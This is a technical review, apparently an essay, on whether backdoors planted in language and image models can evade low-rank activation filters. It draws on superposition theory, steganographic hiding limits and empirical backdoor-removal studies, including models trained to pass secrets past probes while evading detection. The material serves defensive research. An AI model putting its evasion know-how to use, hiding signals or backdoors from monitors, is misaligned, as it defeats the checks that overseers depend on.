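Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, distinguish features that a classifier can detect from features that a network can use. A feature is linearly separable if some linear score is always higher when the feature is present than when it is absent, but the gap can be arbitrarily small. They prove that when two features are only separable in this sense, there may be no MLP layer that makes "both are present" or "at least one is present" separable. Their stricter condition requires a vector r such that

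|r·x − f| < ε

on every input, where f is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. A network can combine features that meet this condition. In a redundant encoding, the model acts if at least one copy is present, so it has to combine the copies in just this way. After a filter has weakened them, a probe might still detect the copies even though the model can no longer use them.

Hänni and colleagues then ask how many neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair of m features. One neuron per pair is enough, because ReLU(a + b − 1) equals 1 when a and b are both 1 and 0 otherwise, but that takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons. They use fewer by connecting each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it responds when at least two features in the subset are active. A later layer reads the AND of one pair by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both features. When few features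 are active at once, the other features in each subset rarely interfere, and averaging reduces the interference that remains.

For inputs that are themselves in superposition, the paper's abstract gives a width of about m^(2/3) neurons, and one of its theorems gives about √m. Both omit logarithmic factors, which can be huge. In the simpler case, where every input feature has its own dimension, the proof uses a width proportional to (log m)⁸/ε². For 10,000 features, (log m)⁸ is about 52 million with natural logarithms, slightly more than the number of feature pairs, so the construction saves no neurons at that size unless the constant is very small.

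These ANDs are a good model of the shifting signal, where every copy is the AND of "trigger present" and one context feature.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit on how many such features a network can compute. For example, a network that reorders m features needs a different parameter setting for each of the m! possible orders, so its parameters must hold at least log₂(m!) bits, which is roughly m log₂ m. A layer of n neurons has about n² parameters, each with a fixed number of bits, so n² must be at least on the order of m log m. The same limit applies to sets of pairwise ANDs, and it still holds if the network may make some errors. A network with n neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, while the number it can store is exponential in n.

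For n = 4,096, the theoretical limit of n²/log₂ n is about 1.4 million, up to an unspecified constant factor. A hundred ANDs of a trigger with different contexts would use less than 0.01% of that, so there is plenty of room for copies. Exact duplicates add very little to the total because they all compute the same function. But a rank-1 filter can delete them, and copies that vary separately need more computation.

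Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to their limit. Their most efficient technique applies when each input feature affects no more outputs than the fourth root of the total. With a million outputs that is about 31, so one trigger feature could supply about 31 context-dependent copies. The basic construction assumes that only a few input features are active at once. Allowing v of them multiplies the required network size by about v·2ᵛ·log m, and v·2ᵛ is over 20 million for v = 20. If real models compute in superposition, they must do it more efficiently or make errors.

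Training won't necessarily find such solutions, but Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in toy networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) shows that the outcome can depend on the loss function. Its toy networks had 100 features and fewer than 100 neurons. With squared error, they learned half the features perfectly and ignored the rest, but with errors raised to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more, they learned all 100 about equally well by sharing neurons. Language models train on neither loss, so the result doesn't show which outcome to expect in them.

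### How crowded are real models?

Extra copies of a signal cause little interference if the model has unused dimensions to hold them, but otherwise they will interfere with something else the model represents. Researchers have argued a good deal in late 2026 about whether models have unused dimensions, mostly in the neurons inside MLPs and less in the residual stream.

In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. In one famous example, the image model InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, now says that no later neuron reads the combination. The essay estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately)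 have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on the chosen thresholds. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) give more direct evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a November paper from Anthropic's fellowship program. They examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password cracker and one about a Gospel author. It adds the name "John" in both cases, because the answers are John the Ripper and the apostle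 John.

The residual stream may have to represent more signals than it has dimensions, even if the MLP neurons don't use superposition. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and each writes its own vector into a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so there are 112 neurons for every dimension. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models near full capacity to use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, arguing that the stream needs compression much more and that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise.

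Few of those neurons might matter at any one time. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those MLPs raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models, and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The largest model's stream has only 5,376 dimensions, so linear readers could not recover all those neurons' contributions separately. But many of the neurons may write nearly the same thing, so their number does not show how many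 dimensions are in use.

Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent related concepts. Ordinary training therefore does seem to produce backup paths. But if ten neurons all add "John" along the same direction, a filter that removes that direction could delete what all ten write, without anyone having to identify the neurons. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If that holds for a backdoor's signal, later layers that write it again would probably use a similar direction.

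However, counting directions may not be enough to tell how many signals fit. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added to the activations. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer toward one task but together steer toward a third, unrelated one. Two copies of a backdoor signal might likewise interfere in ways that a sum of inner products doesn't predict, and a filter that weakens a signal without removing it could change what the signal does.

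### From capacity to backdoors

The geometry shows that a residual stream can hold enough copies of a signal to defeat a low-rank removal filter, if the copies vary separately and each is strong enough for the model to use. Backdoors may actually work this way, but that is an inference, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

The estimates of overlap and noise assume random directions, but training does not choose directions at random. In Gaperon, some of the attention heads that respond to the trigger write along directions close to those they use for ordinary French. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after the additional training that gave models backdoors and other planted behaviors, and concluded that this training reuses functions the neurons had already learned. A backdoor that reuses existing functions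 may add few new directions, however much room the stream has.

It is also unclear why training would produce copies that vary separately. Once one path reliably triggers the behavior, the loss on poisoned samples is low, so little gradient remains to build another. The backup paths for ordinary facts suggest that some redundancy develops anyway, but those facts may appear in many different contexts during training. Training on a backdoor with one fixed phrase and one fixed response creates much less pressure to learn a different signal for each context.

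## What do steganography results say about hiding a signal by spreading it thinly?

A residual stream has room for many copies of a signal, but every copy changes the activations in a way a defender might notice. One apparent solution is to spread the signal across many very faint parts. Researchers in steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking object, have developed theory on how well this works.

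### Measuring how well a message is hidden

In the standard setup, Alice sends Bob ordinary objects, such as photographs, that may contain hidden messages, and a warden inspects them on the way. An object with no message is called a cover. Alice fails as soon as the warden can tell that there is a message, even if the warden can't read it.

Christian Cachin proposed measuring Alice's security by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between covers and objects that carry a message:

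D = Σ P_c(x) log [P_c(x) / P_s(x)]

Here P_c(x) is the probability of object x among covers, and P_s(x) is its probability among objects with a message. D is zero only when the two distributions are identical, in which case no warden can do better than guess. As Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, explains, D also limits every possible detector when it is above zero. If a detector wrongly flags a share α of the covers and misses a share β of the messages, then

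α log [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log [(1 − α) / β] ≤ D

A detector that never raises a false alarm has α = 0, so its miss rate β is at least e^(−D), where D is calculated with natural logarithms. If D is 0.02, this detector misses at least 98% of the messages.

The same bound applies to a backdoored network, because its later layers must distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones. Here the covers are a layer's activations on clean inputs, at all token positions together, and the objects with a message are its activations on triggered inputs. If the planted behavior appears on 98.9% of triggered inputs, as with Gaperon's French trigger, and on 0.1% of clean ones, D must be at least 4.5 at that layer. A working backdoor therefore can't be perfectly hidden from someone who can compare triggered and clean activations, because the later layers couldn't detect a perfectly hidden signal either.

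This also gives a condition that guarantees a filter works. If the filter acts at every position and reduces D to 0.02, and the behavior still appears on 0.1% of clean inputs, the ASR can't exceed about 2.4%, however the signal is encoded. Making the class means equal doesn't guarantee a small D, which is why the shifting signal could survive linear erasure. But D is very hard to estimate over thousands of dimensions, and it may stay large just because the trigger's words themselves change the activations, so the ASR is again the more useful measurement.

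### The square-root law

A sender can hide a message perfectly if she knows the exact distribution of covers, the ordinary files in which messages are hidden, but nobody knows this distribution for photographs. Real systems are imperfect, and the amount of information a sender can safely hide with them grows only with the square root of the cover's size.

In the simplest version of the law, a cover consists of n independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability p. The message changes that probability to q for m randomly chosen bits. The warden counts the ones. The message shifts the expected count by m(q − p), while the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), so detection depends on m/√n. By Ker's theorem, an almost perfect detector exists if this ratio grows without limit as n increases, and every detector ends up close to guessing if the ratio shrinks to zero.

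For example, let n be 1 million, p be 0.5 and q be 0.6. The standard deviation is 500. A message that uses 1,000 bits shifts the count by 100, or a fifth of a standard deviation, and D is about 0.02. If the cover is four times as large, the standard deviation doubles to 1,000, so the message can use only 2,000 bits at the same risk. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) makes the same comparison, with four times the cover allowing twice the message. If Alice instead kept using one bit in a thousand, a cover of 100 million bits would shift the count by two standard deviations, and an even larger cover would reveal the message.

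The theorem assumes covers much simpler than photographs, although Filler, Ker and Fridrich extended it to covers in which each element depends on the one before, in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*. Alice and Bob also need a secret key that grows at least in proportion to the message. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), Ker and three colleagues tested the law on three real steganography methods, and Ker reports that the performance of the detectors of the time followed it. But *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) points out that texture matters as well as size, because a uniform image hides a message much less well than a textured one, and concludes that the law isn't usable as it stands.

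The law also has exceptions. With perfect steganography, the amount that can be hidden safely grows in direct proportion to the size of the cover. It can also grow this fast when Alice can write the cover herself (*Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, 2016). This second exception may apply to backdoors, because whoever trains a model shapes its activations on both ordinary and triggered text.

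A bigger difference between the two settings is that Alice's warden inspects objects that may contain a message, while a backdoor's signal is absent, or nearly so, without the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger therefore has only covers to inspect, and collecting more of them may not help. A defender who knows the trigger can collect inputs that all carry the signal at full strength, so the evidence grows in proportion to the number of inputs. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, explains that Alice avoids this problem by letting her total message grow only with √n when she sends n images, so that each image carries less as n increases. A backdoor can't do this, because its signal has to work on every triggered input.

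The law is also about detection, while a filter can work without detecting anything. An active warden, who alters the objects instead of only inspecting them, is a closer match for a filter. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, showed that when the sender and receiver share no secret key, the number of errors needed to destroy their message grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. Using a larger cover can therefore make a message less robust. This result doesn't determine what rank a filter needs, since deleting directions differs from introducing errors at individual places, but it is a good reason not to assume that spreading a signal always protects it.

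### Faint marks over many coefficients

Spread-spectrum watermarking, which dates from the 1990s, spreads a signal thinly through an image so that its owner can recognize the image later. The signal is a long, random-looking pattern that slightly changes many of the image's coefficients (the numbers that describe it). To check an image, the owner measures how well its coefficients match the pattern.

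Suppose the mark adds either +0.1 or −0.1 to each of 10,000 coefficients, which otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Any one coefficient gives almost no evidence of the mark. But if the owner flips the sign of each coefficient where the mark is negative and then adds them up, the mark contributes 1,000 to a total whose standard deviation is only 100, so the signal is 10 standard deviations. If an editor erases 1,000 of the coefficients, the signal is still about 9.5 standard deviations.

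The whole mark is still a single direction, so a rank-1 filter along the pattern removes it entirely, despite the robustness that makes thin spreading look attractive for a backdoor. The mark is safe only while the pattern stays secret, and reusing the pattern on many images exposes it.

Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024) showed in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* that simple averaging can extract a watermark. They took the difference between the average of a set of marked images and the average of a set of unmarked ones. The images' own content averages out, and the watermark remains if it is the same in every marked image. The two sets don't have to contain the same images, but matched pairs give a cleaner estimate because the content cancels within each pair.

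The researchers tested ten image watermarks and two audio watermarks. Subtracting the estimated pattern brought detection close to chance or below it for five of the image methods, whose patterns depend little or not at all on the image. Subtraction failed against methods that adapt the mark to each image. Their detectors stayed more than 95% accurate once the average had stabilized. For one of those methods, the average difference between paired images approached zero, so there was no pattern to subtract.

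A defender who averages trigger differences does almost the same calculation. The image-independent marks correspond to the fixed signal, and the adaptive marks correspond to the shifting signal.

Yang and colleagues also tested an intermediate case, in which the marked images carried a mixture of patterns. For the Tree-Ring watermark, mixing three patterns raised the detector's AUC after the attack from below 0.2 to above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. The mixture resembles the shifting signal, but with three directions instead of eight. If the patterns are orthogonal and equally common, subtracting their average leaves two-thirds of a mark's energy, while a rank-3 filter would remove all of it. The attack only subtracted an average, so its failure on adaptive marks doesn't show how many directions those marks occupy.

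Watermarking is only an analogy for hiding a backdoor, and the two differ in several ways. Someone removing a watermark has marked images but usually not the owner's pattern, while a defender may have no triggered inputs but does have the network's weights, including those of the layers that read the signal. A watermark is also passive, whereas a network's later layers can respond to a backdoor's signal or write it again.

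Still, faintness gives a fixed signal little protection from a defender who knows the trigger, because the network has to detect the signal on a single input, while the defender can average over thousands. Suppose the defender takes the difference in activations between paired inputs with and without the trigger, and each difference contains a signal of strength 5 along a fixed direction, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. If the defender averages 100 pairs and deletes the resulting direction, 62% of the signal's energy remains, and a layer reading along the signal's direction still receives a signal of strength 3.1. With 1,000 pairs, these figures fall to 14% and 0.7. Spreading the signal over more coordinates doesn't change them, but a stream four times as wide needs four times as many pairs for the same accuracy.

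Korzhik, Morales-Luna and Nebaeva (2012) studied a similar case, in which a warden sees a spread-spectrum message only through noise but may know the original cover. A defender who has the clean activation for each triggered one is in roughly the same position. Korzhik et al. proved that the square-root law also holds in this case, so the amount of information that can be safely hidden per coefficient falls to zero as the cover grows.

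### How much data can weights hold?

Several papers have measured the "steganographic capacity" of neural networks, meaning the amount of data that their weights can hold without a loss of accuracy. The numbers are large. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models*, trained three networks to sort malware into ten families and overwrote the least significant bits of their weights. Each network could lose at least 20 of the 32 bits in every weight with little effect on accuracy. The largest, a transformer with 175.7 million weights, could lose 24 bits per weight, which comes to about 0.53 GB. (The paper gives 3.92 GB, but that figure counts bits as bytes.)

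*On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (Agrawal, Jou and colleagues, 2023) did the same with ten models and found capacities from 7.04 KB, for a logistic regression with 2,560 weights, to 44.74 MB, for the image network InceptionV3. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (Mei and Stamp, 2025) tested nine pretrained image models and found that the lowest 18 to 24 bits of each weight, depending on the model, could be set to zero before accuracy fell by more than 1%.

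These experiments measure spare precision in the weights. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for its sign, eight for its scale and 23 for its digits. Clearing the lowest 20 bits leaves the sign, the scale and three bits of digits, so each weight keeps roughly the same value. Current language models commonly store weights in 16 bits, so they have much less spare precision.

We can infer little about spare directions in a network's weights from their spare precision. Mei and Stamp also compressed the same nine models by reducing the rank of their weight matrices, again aiming to lose no more than 1% accuracy. This saved 18% to 43% of the storage, compared with 56% to 75% from clearing bits. More importantly, data in the lowest bits counts as hidden because it doesn't change what the network does, whereas a backdoor's signal has to. The amount of data that weights can hide is therefore almost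 no evidence about whether a backdoor can survive an activation filter.

### How much can activations hold?

Measurements on vectors inside language models are more relevant. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) calculates that a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers holds 32,768 bits, enough to specify about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. To measure how much of this capacity a model can use, the researchers kept the model frozen and optimized input vectors until the model reproduced a chosen text from them. Llama-3.2-1B could recover 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors.

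In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard by requiring the model to reproduce the text without error. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens from one vector. The model can predict much of any text by itself, so the vector had to supply only part of the information, measured at about 4,400 bits. That is about 7% of the 65,536 bits that its 4,096 numbers can hold at 16 bits each.

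These vectors damaged the model's other abilities. When Tarasov and colleagues put one in front of a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell moderately, even though the original text was also in the prompt. When the model had to write an answer, its performance collapsed almost entirely. Blocking the vector's interactions in the early layers restored the lost ability. The model couldn't use the large amount of information stored in the vector and work normally at the same time.

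When the researchers repeated the optimization from the same starting point with different learning rates, they reached vectors that worked equally well but were far apart and nearly orthogonal. A model can therefore produce the same output in response to very different vectors, as redundant encoding requires. But the researchers supplied these vectors one at a time. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would make a model produce several of them at once, or that any of them would survive a filter at a later layer.

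Storing information without changing the model's behavior is much easier. In *Your Model Is Leaking*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) hid short labels in the residual streams of eleven models. A separate decoder recovered 91% to 100% of the labels on nine of the models, while the models' outputs barely changed and five detectors performed close to chance. However, the models themselves did not have to act on the labels.

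### Why storage is rarely the limit

A trigger is either present or absent, so its state takes one bit to record. One vector can hold thousands of bits that a model can use, so a backdoor is very unlikely to run out of storage. A redundant encoding uses up more directions than a simple one, but counting bits can't distinguish the two, because a hundred copies of one bit still contain only one bit of information. The tighter limits arise because the network must write the signal, act on whatever survives the filter, and still behave normally despite interference between features.

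The best steganographic evidence therefore comes from models that have to use what they hide. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) studied five language models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, that had learned to pass on a 32-bit secret from the prompt in ordinary-looking text. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) had already found that linear probes on the activations could often tell such models from normal ones. Westphal and colleagues confirmed this, with at least one of their two kinds of probe flagging each model. But both kinds missed all five versions trained to avoid detection, which still passed on the complete secret 58% to 79% of the time. Those versions' average scores on six standard benchmarks were 1 to 8 points below those of the original models.

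Models can use a hidden signal that simple probes miss, sometimes with little downside. Westphal and colleagues argue that the activations still contained the secret when the probes missed it, but in a form that depended on details such as word choice. When they tested the models on sentences from a fixed template, in which only a few topic words varied, both kinds of probe detected all five again.

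The shifting signal behaves similarly, since within any single context the trigger always changes the activations in the same direction. A defender who knows the trigger could therefore measure that direction separately in several narrow kinds of text and compare the results. The filter would still have to cover every context. Westphal and colleagues tested whether probes could detect the secret, but they did not test whether deleting directions would stop the model from passing it on.

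## Do ordinary backdoors sit in one direction or a few?

The most direct way to test whether a backdoor needs many directions is to delete one and measure the attack success rate again. Researchers have done this in language and image models, and deleting a single direction, or one at each layer, usually disabled the backdoor. But they planted these backdoors in simple ways and didn't try to make them hard to filter.

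### NEEDLE

Kim and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests on language models, using a method they call NEEDLE. They planted the same six backdoors in both Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, combining two triggers with three behaviors. One trigger is the made-up word "BadMagic", and the other is a short statement of the current year at the start of the prompt. The three behaviors are insulting the user ("You are stupid!"), refusing a harmless request with a stock sentence, and putting a fake secret key into code. The key should appear only if the prompt contains the trigger and asks for code.

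To estimate the backdoor direction, the researchers had the backdoored model answer 100 ordinary prompts and a triggered copy of each. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each response, then over each set of responses, and subtracted the ordinary average from the triggered one. They then removed the part of this difference along the ordinary average and scaled the rest to length 1, which gave one direction b per layer.

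The edit's effect depends heavily on which tokens are used to measure the directions. On the insult backdoor, a simpler version of the edit reduced the ASR to 5.5% on Gemma and 2.5% on Qwen when it used directions averaged over whole responses. Directions measured only at the last prompt token left the ASR at 100% on Gemma and 9% on Qwen. On Gemma, at least, the model depends on a different direction while writing than the one that separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones before it starts.

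Because b is an average over responses, it reflects both the trigger and what the model writes. When Kim and colleagues translated b into vocabulary, the insult backdoor gave words such as "stupid" and "idiot", and the fake-key backdoor gave "KEY" and "SECRET". Pieces of the trigger, such as "Bad" and "MAGIC", also appeared.

### Why NEEDLE protects four other directions

Deleting b alone disables the backdoor but also makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests. With Gemma's insult backdoor, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by 14 percentage points, because b overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse them.

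Arditi and colleagues had traced refusal to a single direction, but most of b's overlap is with other refusal directions. For Gemma's insult backdoor, b had an average cosine similarity of 0.11 with the main refusal direction and 0.40 with a four-dimensional refusal subspace. Kim and colleagues built this subspace by pairing 100 refusals of harmful requests with 100 responses that complied. The average difference gave the first direction, and a singular value decomposition of the remaining variation between pairs gave the other three.

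These directions also affect behavior. On harmful requests that Gemma had refused, deleting the main direction at one layer lowered the refusal rate from 95% to 48%. Deleting only the other three lowered it to 27%, and deleting all four lowered it to 18%. Changes of the same size along random directions left it between 56% and 92%. So one direction does not capture refusal in Gemma, even though the same model holds a backdoor largely in one direction per layer.

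NEEDLE removes b without changing what a layer writes along the refusal directions. If the columns of R are the four refusal directions, the part of b outside their subspace is u = (I − RRᵀ)b. Every edited matrix W that writes into the stream becomes

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / (uᵀu)

Since bᵀu = uᵀu, the new matrix satisfies bᵀW′ = 0, so the module's output no longer has a component along b. Since Rᵀu = 0, it also satisfies RᵀW′ = RᵀW, so the module's output along the refusal directions stays the same for any given input. The edit is impossible if b lies in the refusal subspace, and it must be larger the closer b is to that subspace.

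Editing one layer changes the inputs to the next, so the refusal components can still shift. NEEDLE edits the layers in order, from 12 to 34. After each edit, it fits a small correction to the MLP's output matrix that moves the refusal components back toward their original values. On Gemma's insult backdoor, the full method limited the rise in harmful responses to 5.8 points.

### The results, and the hardest case

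Kim and colleagues measured the ASR on 200 triggered prompts per backdoor.

| Behavior and trigger | Gemma-3-4B, ASR before and after | Qwen3-4B, ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Insult, made-up word | 100% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| Insult, year | 100% → 0.5% | 100% → 1% |
| Refusal, made-up word | 100% → 0% | 97.5% → 11.5% |
| Refusal, year | 100% → 6.5% | 99% → 15.5% |
| Fake key, made-up word | 98.5% → 0% | 99% → 0% |
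| Fake key, year | 98.5% → 0% | 99% → 0% |
| Average | 99.50% → 1.67% | 99.08% → 5.00% |

The edit lowered average benchmark scores by less than 1% of their value on both models. A rival defense that uses the same knowledge of the trigger fine-tunes the model to answer triggered prompts normally. It left the fake-key backdoors with an ASR of 84% to 91.5%.

These results are direct evidence against a redundant encoding whose copies vary separately. In the earlier example with eight such copies, the backdoor still worked on about 80% of triggered inputs after a filter deleted the mean difference, while most of the backdoors here worked on 3% or fewer. The results don't rule out copies that always appear in the same proportions.

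The planted refusals were the hardest to remove. Triggered responses are refusals and ordinary ones are not, so the usual average difference mostly measures refusal, which NEEDLE is designed to protect. For these backdoors, Kim and colleagues put the same ordinary answer after both versions of each prompt, so that only the trigger differed. The resulting signal was roughly 100 to 10,000 times weaker than the one for the insult. They attribute the remaining ASR to the conflict between removing the backdoor and protecting refusal. Some ASR could also remain because part of the signal lies outside b, and the ASR alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

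All these results assume the defender already knows the trigger and how it is inserted. Kim and colleagues also state that their six attacks don't cover backdoors designed to evade this kind of removal.

### Different backdoors, some of the same features

If separately trained backdoors use the same few directions, a defender might be able to filter a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They gave the same triggered prompts to a backdoored model and the original model, and ranked the SAE features by how much their average strength differed between the two.

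They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B and kept the top ten features for each. The first backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests (a "jailbreak"), the second makes it print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and the third locks the model until the user supplies a password. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists. The SAE has about 65,000 features, so this much overlap is very unlikely by chance. But some of the five might change under any similar fine-tuning, even without a backdoor.

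The researchers then subtracted a multiple of each feature's direction from the activations on triggered prompts. They tested the three original backdoors and four others that they had not used to choose the features. The table gives the reduction in ASR, in percent, for each feature.

| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (original) | 98 | 89 | 98 | 16 | 56 |
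| "Watching" (original) | 100 | 97 | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Password (original) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal (new) | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Unsafe advice for one country (new) | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
| Wrong sentiment label, fine-tuned (new) | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong sentiment label, weights edited directly (new) | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

For three of the four new backdoors, subtracting at least one of the features cut the ASR by 80% or more, but no single feature worked on all of them. The password backdoor differs because its trigger restores normal behavior. Subtracting the features had no effect on it, but adding some of them unlocked the model without the password.

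In the jailbreak results, subtracting any one of three different features cut the attack success rate by at least 89%. If the features were redundant copies, the remaining two would still produce the behavior, so the behavior seems to depend on all three. The evidence is not conclusive, because subtracting a vector is a cruder intervention than a removal filter. A filter sets the component along a direction to zero, while subtraction can push it far below zero and disrupt behavior that didn't depend on that feature.

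In the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, adding any one of the five features to clean prompts could produce the planted behavior, at rates from 65% to 91%, but only F33881 was of much use for stopping it. Several directions can therefore start this behavior, although the trigger seems to rely mainly on one. Sentiment labeling may be unusually easy to influence, however, because the model only has to choose one label instead of another.

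Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognize triggered prompts. They trained it only on the jailbreak backdoor, using the ten features that changed most for that backdoor, and then tested it on the others without retraining. Across six models, its average AUROC, which includes the jailbreak backdoor, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, one version of the classifier scored 0.98 on one backdoor but 0.29 on another, where it tended to rank clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. It scored 0.52 on the backdoor planted by editing weights. Some signal therefore carries over between backdoors, but far too little to serve as an alarm by itself.

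The paper's appendix describes a backdoor that the shared features did not capture. Following an experiment by Betley and colleagues, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples that linked the year 2027 to Israeli food and other years to dishes from random countries. The model then favored Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. Betley and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor because the model generalizes to questions its training examples never covered. The five shared features did not respond strongly to this trigger or reliably stop the behavior.

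This backdoor doesn't depend on the features that other backdoors share, but it may still depend on only a few. Mahmoud and colleagues found two other features that consistently controlled the bias, both specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel. A defender who filtered only the shared features would therefore miss this backdoor.

### Image models, where the trigger can vary

The triggers so far are short, fixed strings, which might be why the signal is so uniform. Image backdoors allow a harder test because some of their triggers change with every picture. For example, WaNet, one of the attacks Karayalçin and colleagues studied, slightly warps each image.

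The researchers took 33 backdoored vision transformers with an ASR of at least 90%. For each, they chose the layer whose average trigger difference best described the backdoor and edited the model so that no layer could write along that direction. The average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The edited models labeled 64.7% of triggered images correctly, and the researchers attribute at least part of the shortfall to the triggers distorting the images.

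In a classifier, the planted behavior is to choose one target class, so the edit might have worked by preventing the model from ever choosing that class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, that would have lowered clean accuracy by up to about 10 points. It fell by 1.5 points, so the edit did not simply block the class. The accuracy figures can't settle this for the other two datasets, which have 100 and 200 classes, because losing one class would lower accuracy by a point at most.

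One attack, Blended, which mixes a fixed picture into the whole image, survived on CIFAR-100. Karayalçin and colleagues report that every other attack's ASR fell below 5%, but the average ASR over the 13 CIFAR-100 models was 15.9%, which implies an average of roughly 50% or more for Blended. Its signal may start out more dispersed because the early layers have to recognize a different part of the picture at each position, but this is at most part of the explanation, since the same edit removed Blended on CIFAR-10.

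Triggers that vary from image to image are more informative because they could produce a different signal for every input, like the shifting signal in the earlier example. Early layers in these models may detect the trigger in different ways, but by the later layers the signal was mostly the same across inputs, and one direction was enough to control the output.

### A diffuse change in the weights can have a concentrated effect

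*ProjLens* (2026) studies backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that can also read images. A small two-layer network called a projector converts an image encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. The researchers planted four backdoors by training only the projector, updating all its weights rather than using a low-rank adapter. The backdoors had attack success rates from 82% to 98%.

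They first examined the weight update, the difference between each projector matrix before and after poisoned training. The update looked diffuse, because its largest singular component held less than half the energy for one backdoor and about 20% for the others. But removing a few of the largest components often restored normal behavior. One backdoor made the model refuse to answer questions about noisy images, which cut its accuracy on them to 6%. Removing the largest component from the second matrix raised accuracy to 66%, about the same as on clean images.

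Rebuilding the backdoor took more than one component. When the researchers added only the largest component of the update to a clean projector, the attack success rate was 0%. Adding the three largest to both matrices raised it to 75.4%. One of the four backdoors, which appends a fixed sentence to image captions, also survived the removal of up to five components from either matrix. The caption score was still between 0.31 and 0.42, compared with 0.92 on clean images.

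The rank of a weight update can differ from the number of directions in the activations, so the researchers also compared the outputs of the clean and poisoned projectors. Poisoned training shifted every image's vectors in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 for one backdoor and above 0.99 for the other three. Images without the trigger also moved in this direction, but the distance differed, which the paper links to the size of the incoming image features. For the refusal backdoor, the direction translated into words such as "I" and "m", which begin the planted reply "I'm sorry". This shift resembles the fixed signal in the earlier example, except that its strength varies.

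*ProjLens* found no individual neurons that responded only to the trigger. By contrast, *Lazare, veni foras*, a November 2026 Microsoft study by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, showed that a backdoor can sit in fewer than ten neurons. The study also showed that this concentration helps defenders, whose tools flagged 91.4% of the altered models with a false-positive rate of 9.7%.

### Planted and unknown backdoors in the last layer

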